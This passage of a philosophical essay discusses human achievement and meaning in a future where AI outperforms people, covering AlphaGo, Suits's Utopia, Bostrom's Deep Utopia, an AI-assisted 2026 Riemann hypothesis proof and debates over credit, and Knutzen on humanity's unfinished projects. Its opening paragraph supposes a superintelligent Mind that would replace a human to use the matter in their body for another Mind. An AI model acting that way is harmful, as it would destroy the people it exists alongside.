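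The same commenter thinks that Minds would have a use for humans too, because two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. A reply shows that this argument can fail if the matter in a human body could be used to build a second Mind. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, while a human can make one widget or one gadget. If the human is there anyway, the Mind gains a little by leaving one widget to the human. But a Mind and a human together can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, whereas two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. On these numbers, a Mind that cared only about output would replace the human.

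One commenter thinks people who say they want others to need them may really want status, and suggests creating new people who care little about status, so that everyone alive now can be impressive among them. Superintelligences could also stage adventures that make each person a hero, who would receive sincere admiration. This ought to satisfy anyone who wants only admiration, but not someone who wants to save the world, because the world in the adventure was never in danger. The two wishes are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, since people who do something important usually win admiration for it.

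### Lee Sedol and the fighter jet

Lee Sedol had won only one of his five games against the program AlphaGo when he retired from professional Go in 2019. He said that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brett Karlan asks whether Lee was right to despair. Karlan acknowledges that Lee may also have retired because of the politics of Korean Go, but thinks the worry deserves an answer whatever his motives.

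Taken at his word, Lee was lamenting that no human could ever again be the greatest Go player of all time. Karlan thinks this loss is real but small. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one would be the greatest of all time, but that rank would be worth almost nothing. If two superb players played a long series and one always won by the slimmest margin, nearly all the value would lie in their games rather than in the winner's rank.

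Karlan also thinks AlphaGo is the wrong sort of rival to measure human players against. A fighter jet could easily beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, but that doesn't make being the fastest human sprinter any less of an achievement. He thinks AlphaGo probably doesn't achieve anything, because playing Go isn't difficult for it in any obvious sense and it seems to lack the beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons.

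One could object that people have always known that other things were faster than they are, while high-level thinking seemed unique to humans. Karlan replies that perfectionists, such as Bradford, want people to develop capacities characteristic of humans, which other beings may have too. Exercising our wills would be no less worthwhile if astronomers discovered aliens with wills as strong as ours. This argument is better than the one about the jet because it would still hold if machines had beliefs and desires.

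AI might instead threaten achievement by making things too easy. Anyone could play brilliant Go by memorising what they learned from a machine. Karlan doubts that this will happen while humans are well short of their limits, because the best players will use the same help to reach a higher level. The recent history of chess supports his view. Programs have dominated the game for more than twenty years, yet by 2020 more people than ever were signing up to play online. Grandmasters have adopted new openings from the programs, and faster forms of chess have become popular.

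But sprinting and chess are both games. People don't run the 400 metres to get somewhere, so a faster jet doesn't diminish the runner's achievement. Medical research is different, because patients need the result. Karlan's own example of displacement shows the difference. Before the program AlphaFold, predicting how a protein would fold took great skill and ingenuity. Humans can still learn that skill, and Karlan sees no reason why learning it should be less of an achievement now. But universities paid these experts because biology needed their results. If a program supplies the results, he writes, the skill will become "a game that could be played for its own sake", and science departments probably won't pay people to play it.

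He then imagines a future in which neural networks make all the significant discoveries in a field and humans merely maintain the networks. He calls this a "science fiction scenario", but one that might not be far away. It looks closer now that AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Humans can also displace themselves, as would happen in Go if enough players quit as Lee did, regardless of what philosophers told them about the game's value.

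Karlan is most worried about inequality. When success means outdoing other people, as it does in Go or in applying to graduate school, those who can afford the best AI training will outperform those who can't. He compares this to motor racing, where young drivers need a lot of money to advance. He said he would be "very surprised" to see free programs with anything like AlphaGo's computing power in the near future. He was too pessimistic, at least about Go, since KataGo, which anyone can download free and run on a good home computer, already played better than any professional. The worry is more serious in research if the best systems remain expensive.

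### When everything becomes a game

Protein folding may become a game, and Bernard Suits imagined a Utopia where every activity would be a game. The hero of his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the insect from Aesop's fable who refuses to work to prepare for winter. In Suits's Utopia, everything is plentiful, nobody is ill, and machines grant every wish, so nobody has to do one thing in order to get another.

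Suits's definition of game playing in terms of unnecessary obstacles, which Hurka borrows, condenses a longer definition with four parts. Players aim at some state of affairs, such as a ball in a hole, and use only permitted means. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand, and the players accept those rules because the rules make the activity possible. Because players supply the obstacles themselves, games can survive in a world without needs. The Grasshopper concludes that game playing "is what makes Utopia intelligible".

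A reviewer of *The Grasshopper* (2018) is not convinced that only games would be left in Utopia. Someone there might learn a musical instrument, and it is hard to see what the unnecessary obstacle would be. One could say the obstacle is refusing to let a machine play the music, but performing music is a different experience from listening to it. The reviewer seems to be right. Still, nobody in Utopia needs the student to play, so music lessons don't solve the problem of the Culture.

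Suits knew that many people would want more than a life of games. The philosopher Alexander Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, quotes Suits's character Skepticus, who says that people like to build houses or do research "to some purpose, you know, not just for the hell of it". The Grasshopper himself suggests that many people might come to doubt whether such a life was worth living.

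Yorke (2018), in a dissertation on Suits, argues that Suits's Utopia requires a culture that humans can't imagine from their present perspective, so nobody can say what its games would be like. Suits was confident that games would be enough, but if Yorke is right, neither Suits nor his critics have grounds for confidence either way.

### Things a machine can't do for you

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) calls a world like Suits's "post-instrumental" because human effort no longer serves any practical purpose in it. According to a review by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs, but people can still fill their lives with hobbies and friendships. Under deep redundancy, even hobbies lose their practical point. Nobody has to exercise, because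 tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, and nobody has to study, because an AI can put knowledge straight into their brains.

In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Without those needs, people might become "contented pleasure blobs". He thinks pleasure alone would be worth more than most people suppose, and that people could also enjoy beauty and understanding. For those who want something to do, he suggests *artificial purpose*, in which people set themselves a goal that includes using only certain means, as in Suits's games.

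Bostrom then looks for purposes that people don't have to make up. Suppose A cares about B and wants B's preferences to be satisfied, and one of those preferences is for A to do something personally. A can't satisfy that preference by having a machine do it. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, gives the example of a wedding speech. If a friend lets an AI write it, the couple may be disappointed even if the speech is very good. Bostrom thinks many traditions are similar, since a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not really be keeping them up.

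B's wish has the same structure as the wish that *we* find the cure. Both are wishes for a particular person or group to do something, so nobody else can satisfy them by doing it instead. Such wishes can make a future full of helpful machines disappointing, but they also give people something to do in it.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* calls some of these purposes "gimmicky". For example, person A could pledge to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so B has to climb it to save A from misery. The wedding speech seems better, probably because the couple would want their friend to write it even if the friend had plenty of other things to do. A's pledge has no point except to give B a purpose. It resembles the "cute little roles" that Yudkowsky says the Minds hand out to humans, although here no Mind could take over B's role.

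Scott Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could work out from people's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, weightlifting would become a contest to see who missed the fewest training sessions. He prefers the idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones without the machines, where a climber who falls really dies. The danger would give climbers' decisions real consequences. It would also force everyone else to decide whether to rescue a dying climber who had changed their mind.

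In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom describes what he calls *quiet values*, which are subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars hidden by daylight, because people hardly notice them while pain and injustice are so urgent. He says that the aesthetic significance of a thing often depends on who did it, why, and by what means. If he is right, authorship might matter more in a world without urgent problems than it does now. But he offers this as a suspicion, and he doesn't claim that only human authorship could have this significance.

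Purposes like these may still leave life less meaningful than before. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts are redundant can't meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against great pleasure, so we can't tell whether life in his utopia would be better overall. Nor can appreciation replace authorship, since loving a symphony is valuable in a different way from having composed it.

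In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson says that in a future of vastly more capable creatures he is "far more interested in what those better creatures would do" than in what someone like him might do there. He also thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich and in control for long. Hanson's greater interest in the better creatures is a problem for Yudkowsky, who asks people which future they would like and expects many of them to want humans in the leading role, because if the future can be built only from our preferences, it has to include Hanson's too.

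### Sending the helper away

Dietz takes up the wish to be useful more directly than Bostrom does. He defines a *contribution* as an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. If you help your nephew with homework that he would have finished just as quickly alone, you have not made a contribution in this sense. An entrepreneur whose yogurt sells very well has not made one either if her customers would have been equally happy with another brand. Dietz thinks that contributions make a life go especially well, and he gives three reasons why people might run out of chances to make them:

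- *Replacement.* Sisyphus is finally allowed to leave his boulder at the top of the hill, where the gods will use it to build a temple. But they have also sent Heracles, who could push it up without breaking a sweat.
- *Improvement.* Sisyphus becomes a gardener on an estate that has no weeds and no room for more flowers.
- *Completion.* Alexander the Great weeps because he has no more worlds to conquer.

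Only replacement depends on the presence of a more capable mind. Humans who did everything themselves could still face the other two problems. Dietz cites evidence that each doubling of a person's income raises their life satisfaction by the same amount. An extra $500 would then do as much for someone who earns $500 a year as an extra $100,000 would for someone who earns $100,000, so helping people becomes more expensive as they get richer. Discoveries might also run out. John Stuart Mill was tormented by the thought that there were only so many beautiful combinations of notes, and that earlier composers must have found most of them. So even in the first of the four futures, humans may not always have something important left to do.

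Dietz's definition is also demanding by ordinary human standards. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, so each at most gave the world the theory somewhat earlier than it would otherwise have had it. It would be strange to conclude that neither achieved much. Dietz can accept this, because he doesn't claim that contributions are the only achievements that matter. But the example suggests someone can do important work without being irreplaceable.

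An obvious solution to the replacement problem is for Sisyphus to ask Heracles to leave. Dietz compares this to banning technologies that threaten people's jobs, and he thinks there is something futile about it. The futility is hard to explain, because Sisyphus does have to push the boulder once Heracles has gone, and sending Heracles away does no harm, since the temple still gets built. Dietz explains it by considering everything Sisyphus does in his life. If Sisyphus had done nothing, Heracles would have stayed and pushed the boulder up, so Sisyphus's life as a whole has made no difference.

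That explanation doesn't cover a case in which Athena sends Heracles away for Sisyphus's sake. There would now be no temple if Sisyphus did nothing, but Dietz still feels that nothing has been gained. He proposes that how much value contributions add to the world depends on what everyone brings about together, which is the same temple whether or not Athena steps in. By this standard, the first and second futures are equally good as far as contributions go, since both contain the same discoveries.

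But Dietz allows that Sisyphus's life may go better once Athena has sent Heracles away. If it does, and nobody else's life goes worse, most people would say Athena has done some good. It is hard to see why Sisyphus's gain wouldn't make the world any better. Dietz himself calls the proposal ambitious and rough.

Yudkowsky's first remedy, keeping superintelligences off the playing field, resembles Athena's plan, but his is easier to defend because he wants people to decide *before* the Minds exist. If humanity never builds them, whether the discoveries get made depends entirely on what humans do with their lives. People who already had Minds and asked them to leave some cures unfound would be more like Sisyphus sending Heracles away.

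Either way, leaving work to humans can harm people who need the results. Nobody is hurt if Sisyphus takes longer to build his temple, but patients may die while they wait for a human researcher. The case for leaving work to humans is much stronger when nobody suffers from the delay, as with a theorem that has no practical use.

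## Mathematics after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics now has a real case of a theorem proved with an AI's help. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, there is a very tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and no human has read all of it.

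A proof can provide at least four different goods:

- *Truth.* The proof establishes that the theorem is true.
- *Understanding.* People who follow the proof see why the theorem is true.
- *Achievement.* Whoever found the proof did something difficult and deserves credit for it.
- *Practice.* Mathematicians work on the problem together, teach the proof and build on it, and this keeps their community going.

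Mathematicians seldom had to choose between these goods, because a good human proof usually provided all four. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) considers a longer list of goals and similarly argues that progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could aim at solving problems and leave the rest unstated. Alpöge's proof provides only some of these goods, so it is easier to see which ones depend on the author.

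### What the Lean proof supplied

The proof settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves exactly the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. As Tao points out, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Mathematicians had also proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those results now hold unconditionally, as they would no matter who had found the proof.

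Proofs written by humans can also contain errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with help from AI models.

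The proof has so far provided very little understanding. Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an unfinished 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and its readable edition about 300,000, so shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

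It is harder to say whose achievement the proof is. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement". Torres summarises reporting that Alpöge spent months using his expertise to guide Claude, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. This makes him more like Clara, who worked for twelve years on her cure, than like Daniel, who typed a request. On Bradford's account, the proof is Alpöge's achievement only if he competently caused it, which presumably depends on how much of Claude's work he planned and understood.

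Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, describes how a novice can beat a chess grandmaster by playing two at once and copying each one's moves against the other. This guarantees either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would call the win meaningful. A person who passes a problem to a machine and then posts its answer is much like the novice. Alpöge is different because he brought his own expertise, but that doesn't make the whole achievement his.

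### Should all the credit go to humans?

Some mathematicians would settle the matter with a rule. A group of researchers drew up the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. One of its twenty-three recommendations about AI and mathematics, which Tao quotes, is headed "Affirm the humanity of authorship". It assigns credit and responsibility to "humans within the mathematical community" rather than to automated systems, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

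Responsibility and credit need different justifications. Someone has to answer for a paper's mistakes and missing citations. It makes sense to give that job to a human even if a machine wrote every line, just as a dog's owner pays for the damage the dog does. Credit is supposed to reflect who did the work, and a rule can't change who did it.

The point about human labour does show that humans deserve some of the credit. Tao notes that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories people had built and rebuilt over centuries. But Alpöge learned his from other people too, and nobody credits his teachers with his theorems. The clause is therefore a sensible rule for journals, at least while machines can't answer for their work, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could achieve something. If one did, the rule would deny it credit it had earned.

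### What happens to mathematical practice

The effect on practice is mixed. Weinreich argues that mathematicians value solving problems more than having solutions, citing the fact that they invite one another to speak about whatever they last proved, however unimportant. He thinks they value the Riemann hypothesis partly because its difficulty prompted a great deal of other research. A solution could end that. Two months earlier, Tao (2026) had worried that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, might appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

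Human mathematicians can spoil a problem for others too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls using a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk to announce what he considers his best theorem. He had left academia and founded a startup, so he was too busy to write up the proof and hoped a young mathematician would. But since he had already claimed the result, nobody had much incentive to.

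A solved problem can still be useful to someone learning mathematics. Gowers (2026) gives an example from his childhood in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, a post about a declaration in which winners of the Fields Medal complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). When he was about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had dealt with that case more than two hundred years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), and noticed that the new numbers rose by six each time. He went on to discover a general rule about differences of powers.

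The young Gowers learned a lot from his failure, even though Euler had already found a proof. But professional mathematicians usually know which problems others have solved, and they can't build a career on solving them again. So the practice of mathematics requires people to do the work themselves, but only some of it requires them to be the first to solve a problem.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

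The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026) that Alpöge's code lacks something essential to a proof, which should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas. A proof also gave people a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they could check it themselves.

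De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had set out the distinction behind this view three months earlier in *After Math*, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. They separate a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, from an intelligible notion, and think a real solution has to satisfy both. An answer alone is like the 42 that Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. They also accept that an insightful argument can fail to establish its conclusion, which holds up progress too.

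The objection about taking someone's word is weaker against a Lean proof than it first seems. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check without trusting Alpöge, although they have to trust the checking programs. Whether to call his code a "proof" is partly a question about words, since the theorem is established either way.

The more important claim is that knowing a theorem is true without understanding why leaves out much of what made proofs worth having. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recounts the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could decide any mathematical question. Rav held that proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, so mathematicians who had only the machine's answers would lose most of what they learn from proofs.

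De Toffoli and Duede's argument about intelligibility is a good reason to want something besides 17 million lines of Lean. But whether a proof is intelligible depends on whether its readers can follow it, and they might follow a machine's proof more easily than a human's. If De Toffoli and Duede are right, Alpöge's proof lacks an explanation, but their argument doesn't require a human to write it.

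### Rewarding people who digest proofs

Tao would respond by changing what mathematicians reward. He divides problem-solving into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally it becomes part of the field's standard theory. He calls the last stage *canonicalization*, in which mathematicians state a result in its natural generality and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks this stage is the slowest and most valuable.

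The Riemann proof has completed only the first two stages. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results, though he noted that it at least had a human author who could help. In his August essay, he had proposed that mathematicians publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard even a computer-verified proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it.

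Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less esteem to whoever is first and more to those who explain, referee and canonicalize results. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson similarly suggests giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have given credit for solving open problems. Reforms like these could produce what Scripter calls an achievement swap, since finding the right proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also take great skill.

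Weinreich doubts that this would work. He thinks checking a flood of AI-generated papers sounds boring rather than prestigious, and that nobody understands an argument as well by reading it as by writing it up. Machines might also take over the digesting. When an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, Tao posted a "digestion" of it on his blog. Weinreich points out that this post reported AI-generated thoughts, as Tao disclosed.

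That is a serious problem for anyone who wants the reform to secure a permanent role for humans. Tao expects AI to be least helpful with canonicalization, because it requires broad agreement among mathematicians, but they might agree that a machine's version was the best. His proposal is easier to defend as a way to understand existing proofs better, and for that purpose it doesn't much matter who digests them.

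### Truth first, understanding later

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks many of his colleagues confuse the aim of mathematics with their own interest in doing it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the aim is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or machines make the discoveries. If AI could help find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, nobody would let researchers refuse to use it because they learned more from running the experiments themselves. He compares mathematicians who want to ban AI to a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that the real goal of travel is to enjoy the journey.

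He also presents them with a dilemma. If solving a problem has no value to the public, it is hard to explain why anyone should pay mathematicians to work on it. If it does have value, keeping AI away from the problem deprives the public of that value. Since Juhász counts understanding as part of the aim, he can agree that a certificate without an explanation is not enough, and add that someone may supply the explanation later.

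On this view, the Riemann proof has only changed the order of events. Mathematicians are now certain of a theorem before they understand it, whereas they used to understand the argument first. They have also worked for some time with proofs that no individual can take in. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the classification of finite simple groups, which took mathematicians decades and fills thousands of pages. He thinks it may "take a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

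This argument depends on a readable account eventually arriving, which isn't certain. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI is more likely to depart from the human proof when a proposition is more complex. AI proofs also cite more distant propositions, which probably makes them harder to read. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, expects machines to produce proofs too convoluted for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not a reader can follow them. These are good reasons to train machines to explain their proofs, but not reasons for humans to be the ones who find them.

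The comparison with cancer is weaker, because nobody was dying for lack of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A fairly small benefit could therefore have justified waiting for humans to prove it, but there would still have to be some benefit.

### If machines explained it perfectly

Suppose a machine now explained the proof so well that every number theorist understood it as thoroughly as if they had discovered it. Tao observes that awkward passages in human proofs help readers by showing where the author struggled. Suppose, then, that the machine also pointed out the hard parts and described its false starts. If Weinreich is right that people have to write up an argument to understand it, the machine could make its students do that too.

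Mathematicians would then know that the hypothesis is true and fully understand why, and much of their practice could continue. De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematics would go on even after an intelligible AI proof, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and sustain a community. That shows humans would have other things to do, but not that anything would be missing from this proof.

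Enayat worries that theorems from AI may lack "a decipherable history and a recognizable 'persona'". The Pythagorean theorem would be just as true without Pythagoras, but his name connects it to a person and a tradition. People might value a human proof for its origin, as they value an original painting. Juhász allows that human proofs could keep a value like that of handcrafted goods. But Alpöge's proof already has a rather dramatic history. Anyone who finds that history inadequate must want a *human* history, and would have to explain why.

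That leaves the discovery itself. Weinreich proposes that any mathematician who shows that they understand a result as well as an author would should be able to claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. Under that rule, all the machine's students could become co-owners of the Riemann proof. If they would still lack something that a discoverer has, then authorship has a value beyond understanding. Ana cares about struggle and understanding but not about species, so she need not find anything missing if the machine had struggled with the proof and understood it. Someone who thinks that a *human* should have found it needs a reason beyond struggle and understanding.

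When an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, every mathematician lost the chance to prove it first, but all except one would have lost that chance if a human had done it. So any reason to regret the AI's proof in particular would have to be a loss to humanity, and humanity would have to be a group whose members can share in an achievement that almost none of them contributed to.

Even people who have devoted their lives to a subject don't always mind who answers its questions. Gamburd tells a story about Sir Horace Lamb, who wrote the standard textbook on fluid motion. In 1932, aged eighty-two, Lamb told a scientific meeting that when he died and went to heaven, he hoped for enlightenment on quantum electrodynamics and turbulence, and that he was more optimistic about the first. Gamburd argues from this that Lamb wanted to see *why* things are so, which a computer's certificate could never have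 shown him. But Lamb was also joking about having someone else explain it to him. If that would have satisfied him, a defender of human authorship has to say what he would still have been missing.

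## Humanity's unfinished projects and who may finish them

If humanity as a group can lose something, it would presumably lose most by dying out. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asks why extinction would be so bad. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that future people could have had. Parfit contrasts them with people who care more about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. These people think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent further achievements of these kinds, the highest of which they expect to come in the future.

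They seem to assume that nobody else would take over. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reads the passage as being about human achievement, and imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. People would survive, but their sciences and arts would end, so anyone who cares only about ideal goods should think this no better than extinction. The survival of the species therefore isn't enough for the ideal goods. It may not be necessary either, since in the fourth future unrelated minds make the discoveries after humans are gone.

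Jonathan Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, wanted the human story in particular to continue. He held that only the welfare of actual people, present or future, counts, so the happiness that merely possible people would enjoy gave him no reason to create them. Yet he felt "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. He regarded this as a personal preference and did not expect it to persuade anyone else. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn Bennett's feeling into a reason others could share.

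### Projects with a finish line

Knutzen begins by noting that most of the exciting developments in human history are recent. Our ancestors needed roughly a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, while quantum mechanics is only about a century old. Because each generation builds on what earlier ones learned, humans are now working on projects that nobody could complete in a lifetime.

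Some of these projects are *telic*, meaning they have a goal that people can reach or at least approach. Knutzen's example is science, whose goal he takes to be a systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal. After seeing the prehistoric paintings in the Lascaux cave, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We can ask whether it would be good for people to keep making art, but it makes little sense to ask whether it would be good for them to complete it.

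Knutzen therefore distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something good going, from *progress-value*, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it. Samuel Scheffler's view that people want things to last when they are attached to them relies on perpetuation-value. So does the view that extinction would be bad because of all the happy lives it would prevent. Bennett's feeling, as Knutzen interprets it, is about progress-value.

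Progress-value requires that people have already begun the project and that its goal is worth reaching for some other reason. A climber, for example, has no reason to reach the summit merely because she has started climbing.

Knutzen also thinks moral goals can't explain why humanity should continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but it gives us no reason to keep the species going, since nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us such a reason.

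People who start a project of this kind will not live to see it finished, and Knutzen uses a relay race to explain how they can still share in its success. Only one runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins. He then imagines a race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners never learn the result, but if the team wins, they have won too. In the same way, a physicist who died in 1900 could share in a theory that somebody completes in 2500.

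If this is right, humanity can share in an achievement even though most people had no direct part in it. Knutzen says that people earn a share through "appropriate participation", and he counts the social support scientists depend on among the things that make their discoveries possible. He doesn't say how much participation is enough. He also doesn't want his view to rest on people's pride in their own contribution, which he thinks would be "strangely narcissistic". Someone who will never contribute to science can still want it to succeed.

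### More meaning or more welfare

Knutzen thinks progress in science is good not only because it makes people's lives better but also because it makes humanity's future more *meaningful*. He thinks either meaning or welfare can increase without the other. He starts with individuals. Susan Wolf, whose view of meaning Danaher and Nyholm apply to work, argues that meaning is part of a good life but not the whole of it. Parents want their child's life to be meaningful enough, but it would be strange to want as much meaning as possible at the expense of everything else.

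A collective future can be meaningful because the individual lives in it are meaningful, or because humanity as a whole is still making cultural progress. Suppose that a million years from now, people still have friends, make art and marvel at the quantum world, but no further cultural progress is possible. Their individual lives may be full of meaning, but their future lacks the second kind, which is the kind that interests Knutzen. To show that it differs from welfare, he imagines that scientific progress makes nobody better off. He thinks it would still be meaningful if people found a unified theory of physical forces.

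He then describes two choices in which average welfare is the same whichever future we choose:

- Humanity can last a long time with little cultural activity, or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential.
- A very large population can live for a short time and make little progress, or a much smaller population can live for a long time and make more.

In both choices, the future with less progress contains more total welfare, because more people live in it. Knutzen thinks it can be rational to choose the future with more progress. The second choice shows that he doesn't simply favour a shorter history. Someone who cares only about total welfare will choose the larger population each time. But if the choices seem at all difficult, we probably care about something besides welfare.

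Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that nobody can say how much such an extra value is worth. His targets include Scheffler and others who think humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people, but the argument seems to apply to Knutzen as well. Suppose half the lives in some future are barely worth living and the other half are bad by the same small amount, so that total welfare is zero. If humanity's survival has any extra value, this future is better than extinction. If making one more life slightly bad means the future is no longer better than extinction, the extra value was tiny. If the future is still better, we can keep making lives worse, one at a time, until it isn't, and Fanciullo thinks any stopping point would be arbitrary.

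This looks like a problem for everyone who values more than one thing. Nobody can say exactly how much pain would make a friendship not worth having, but few people conclude from this that friendship has no value apart from the pleasure it gives. The argument also matters less for the four futures, because lives go equally well in all of them, so even a tiny extra value would make one better than another.

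### A chain of lights that nobody sees

Knutzen raises a harder objection himself. Suppose people all over the world could hold up lights to form a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody is in space to see it, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. The exercise would be pointless. If the value of humanity's achievements doesn't come from anyone's welfare, perhaps completing science would be just as pointless.

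Knutzen replies that this objection assumes that only welfare can give an activity a point, which he denies. Science, unlike the lights, also has a goal worth reaching, and taking part in it can give meaning to people's lives. The second difference helps him less than it seems to, because the objection is about value that remains when nobody gains anything, so he has to rely on the goal.

The goal he describes is the *comprehension* of nature, which requires someone to comprehend it. A complete theory of physics in a file that no mind ever understood would be very much like the lights. A theory that somebody understands is different, even if understanding it doesn't make that person any happier. This seems to be Knutzen's best answer, but it requires only that some mind comprehend nature in the end, not that the mind be human.

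### A species with nothing to finish

On Knutzen's view, if humans had never started any project with a goal, or if they one day finished all the worthwhile ones, there would be no unfinished business to make their extinction bad. Many people will find this implausible, but Knutzen accepts it. He offers unfinished business as only one of several reasons why extinction would be bad, and the others could still apply.

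Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks that Knutzen concedes too much. Wolf thinks a meaningful life requires active engagement in worthwhile projects, but the projects don't need to have an end. If collective meaning works the same way, both art and science can contribute to it. Finishing the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that has been under construction for more than 140 years, would not finish art. Moral projects count too, and they may never end, because even keeping slavery illegal takes continuing effort.

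Masny also thinks that a species without projects would have a reason to start some. Wolf's example of a meaningless life is the Blob, a person who lives in "hazy passivity". The Blob has a reason to find something worth doing, and Masny argues that a species of Blobs would too. If the species could be expected to act on that reason eventually, its extinction would be bad because it would prevent a meaningful future.

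Knutzen's claim that his view is "essentially historical" is also open to question. Masny compares a future in which billions of people complete science in fifty years with one in which just as many people, working just as hard, take five thousand, and finds the two equally meaningful. If they are, extinction is bad because it prevents meaning, much as utilitarians think it is bad because it prevents happiness, and a long history matters only as a means to more meaning.

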